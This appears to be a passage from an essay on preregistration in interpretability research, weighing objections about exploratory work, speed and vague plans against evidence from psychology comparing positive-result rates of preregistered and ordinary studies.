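Interpretability research is mostly exploratory, and some of its best-known findings came from looking without a specific hypothesis. Templeton and colleagues could hardly have preregistered finding a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. The sceptic cites a study which found that knowledge in the language model multilingual BERT transferred best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could not have known beforehand which comparisons would be interesting. If preregistered papers are easier to publish, supervisors may steer students towards safe predictions.

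Supporters of preregistration reply that exploratory work doesn't need it. One researcher who tried Hofman and colleagues' template worried that it would have ruled out an earlier project on transformers, then realised that the project had been exploratory. This reply works for individual papers, but preregistration still puts pressure on what people choose to study. It can also be hard to tell exploratory work from confirmatory work, because a researcher who finds something unexpected can look for an older paper that suggested it, then present the finding as a test of that paper's hypothesis.

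The objection that preregistration slows research is stronger in this field than in medicine. Experiments are quick, other researchers can soon correct a mistake, and a false positive usually wastes computing time rather than harming a patient. Preregistration forms also tend to get longer once they are required. Søgaard and colleagues would therefore require preregistration only for confirmatory work in areas where errors could do serious harm, such as medical or legal applications.

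Their objection assumes that reviewers assess every plan before the work starts. That review is probably the slowest part, but Hofman and colleagues ask only for a timestamp. Errors also get corrected quickly only if somebody repeats the experiment, and few teams can retrain a very large SAE. If a result takes an afternoon to reproduce, though, running more seeds may be a better use of time than writing a detailed plan.

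A study can be preregistered with a plan too vague to limit the researchers' later choices. Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use their preregistration template for a task that involved predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Some named a metric without specifying how to average it over categories, and several needed reminders to commit to a choice. When asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three of the six described steps that involved using the test data again. With six participants and no comparison group, the study can't show whether the template improves research, but it does show that people can fill in a form without writing a precise plan or understanding why the plan matters.

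Running the analysis on dummy data before the freeze would expose many of these gaps. But a team could still explore the real data first and then register only the hypothesis that worked, a problem the sceptic also raises. Testing on new data or new SAEs would prevent this.

The sceptic also points out that negative results are harder to establish than positive ones. One good result is enough to show that a method can help, but showing that it never helps would require testing every setting. The supporter concedes that preregistration doesn't change this. The "not supported" verdict in the invented study, for example, applies only to one new loss term at one hook site in one model.

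The last objection is that preregistering a bad metric doesn't fix it. Hofman and colleagues accept this, and Mahale's own study provides an example. Mahale predicted that the statements would disagree more often than the circuits' answers to individual prompts, by more than 10 percentage points. On the preregistered metric, the gap was 33 points, a clear pass. But the pass came from pooling circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the gap fell short of 10 points at six of the ten sizes and was negative at five.

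Mahale reports both results, so readers can see the problem, but the preregistration didn't prevent it. A team can reduce the risk by trying the metric on cases with known answers, such as a deliberately broken SAE, before freezing the plan. The plan can also list the subgroups in which the result should hold.

### Do preregistered studies report fewer positive results?

If preregistration limits selective reporting, preregistered studies should confirm their hypotheses less often. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. In a Registered Report, the journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

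Ordinary preregistration may have a much smaller effect. In *Preregistration in practice* (2023), van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues left out Registered Reports and matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others on related topics. The average share of positive results was almost the same in both groups. The preregistered studies did have larger samples (a median of 216 participants against 116) and more often included a power calculation (55% against 23%).

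They also summarise two earlier comparisons that mixed Registered Reports with ordinary preregistrations. A separate review, *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, covers research linking brain measurements to psychological traits and counts the studies with at least one significant result.

| Comparison | Preregistered | Not preregistered | Type of preregistration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | 44% | 96% | Registered Reports only |
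| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 61% or 66% (the summary gives both) | Mixed |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% | Mixed |
| van den Akker and colleagues | 69% | 68% | Ordinary only |
| *Brain Association Studies in 2024* | 81% (21 of 26) | 97% (475 of 489) | Any mentioned in the paper |

Researchers were not randomly assigned to preregister in any of these comparisons, so other differences could explain the gaps. People who preregister may already be more careful, or may choose different questions. In the brain review, for example, all three replications were among the 26 preregistered studies. Scheel and colleagues also found their ordinary papers by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis", which may not give a typical sample.

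Could the ordinary papers simply have tested better hypotheses with larger samples? If a share t of the hypotheses are true and the studies have power w to detect a true effect, the expected share of positive results at the 5% level is

tw + 0.05(1 − t)

For this to reach 96%, both t and w would have to be about 96% or higher. In *Preregistration and Predictivism*, the philosopher Choi describes a similar argument by Scheel and colleagues, who consider such high values implausible. This is good evidence that selective reporting inflates the share of positive results in the ordinary literature. It doesn't show that frozen plans explain the lower figure for Registered Reports, because the journals that publish them also agree to publish negative results.

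The near-identical figures for ordinary preregistration don't prove that it has no effect, either. With 68% positive results in the unregistered group, the 99% interval allows a preregistered figure of roughly 55% to 79%. Van den Akker and colleagues also counted results differently in the two groups. They used the first result for each planned hypothesis in preregistered studies, but nearly every result that wasn't labelled a check or exploratory in the others. Their sample also included only published papers, and Choi cites an estimate that close to half of the preregistrations on OSF remain unpublished. If those unpublished studies found mostly negative results, the published ones would overstate how often preregistered studies get positive results.

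Random assignment would separate the effect of preregistration from the traits of researchers who choose it. *Randomized Trial of Registered Reports* (2022), from the Center for Open Science, proposes such a trial. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues claimed that rigorous methods, including preregistration, had led to highly replicable findings. As Choi recounts, critics objected that the study had no control condition and that the team hadn't preregistered its main causal claim. The journal later retracted the paper.

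The preregistered interpretability studies by Mahale, Richards, Sion, Tran, and Zhang and colleagues don't provide comparable evidence, because nobody sampled them systematically or matched them with unregistered studies. Four of the five missed their main prediction or an important early one, but this isn't a success rate for the field. A matched comparison would need about 15 papers in each group to detect a difference as large as Scheel and colleagues found, and about 215 in each to detect a fall from 68% to 55%.
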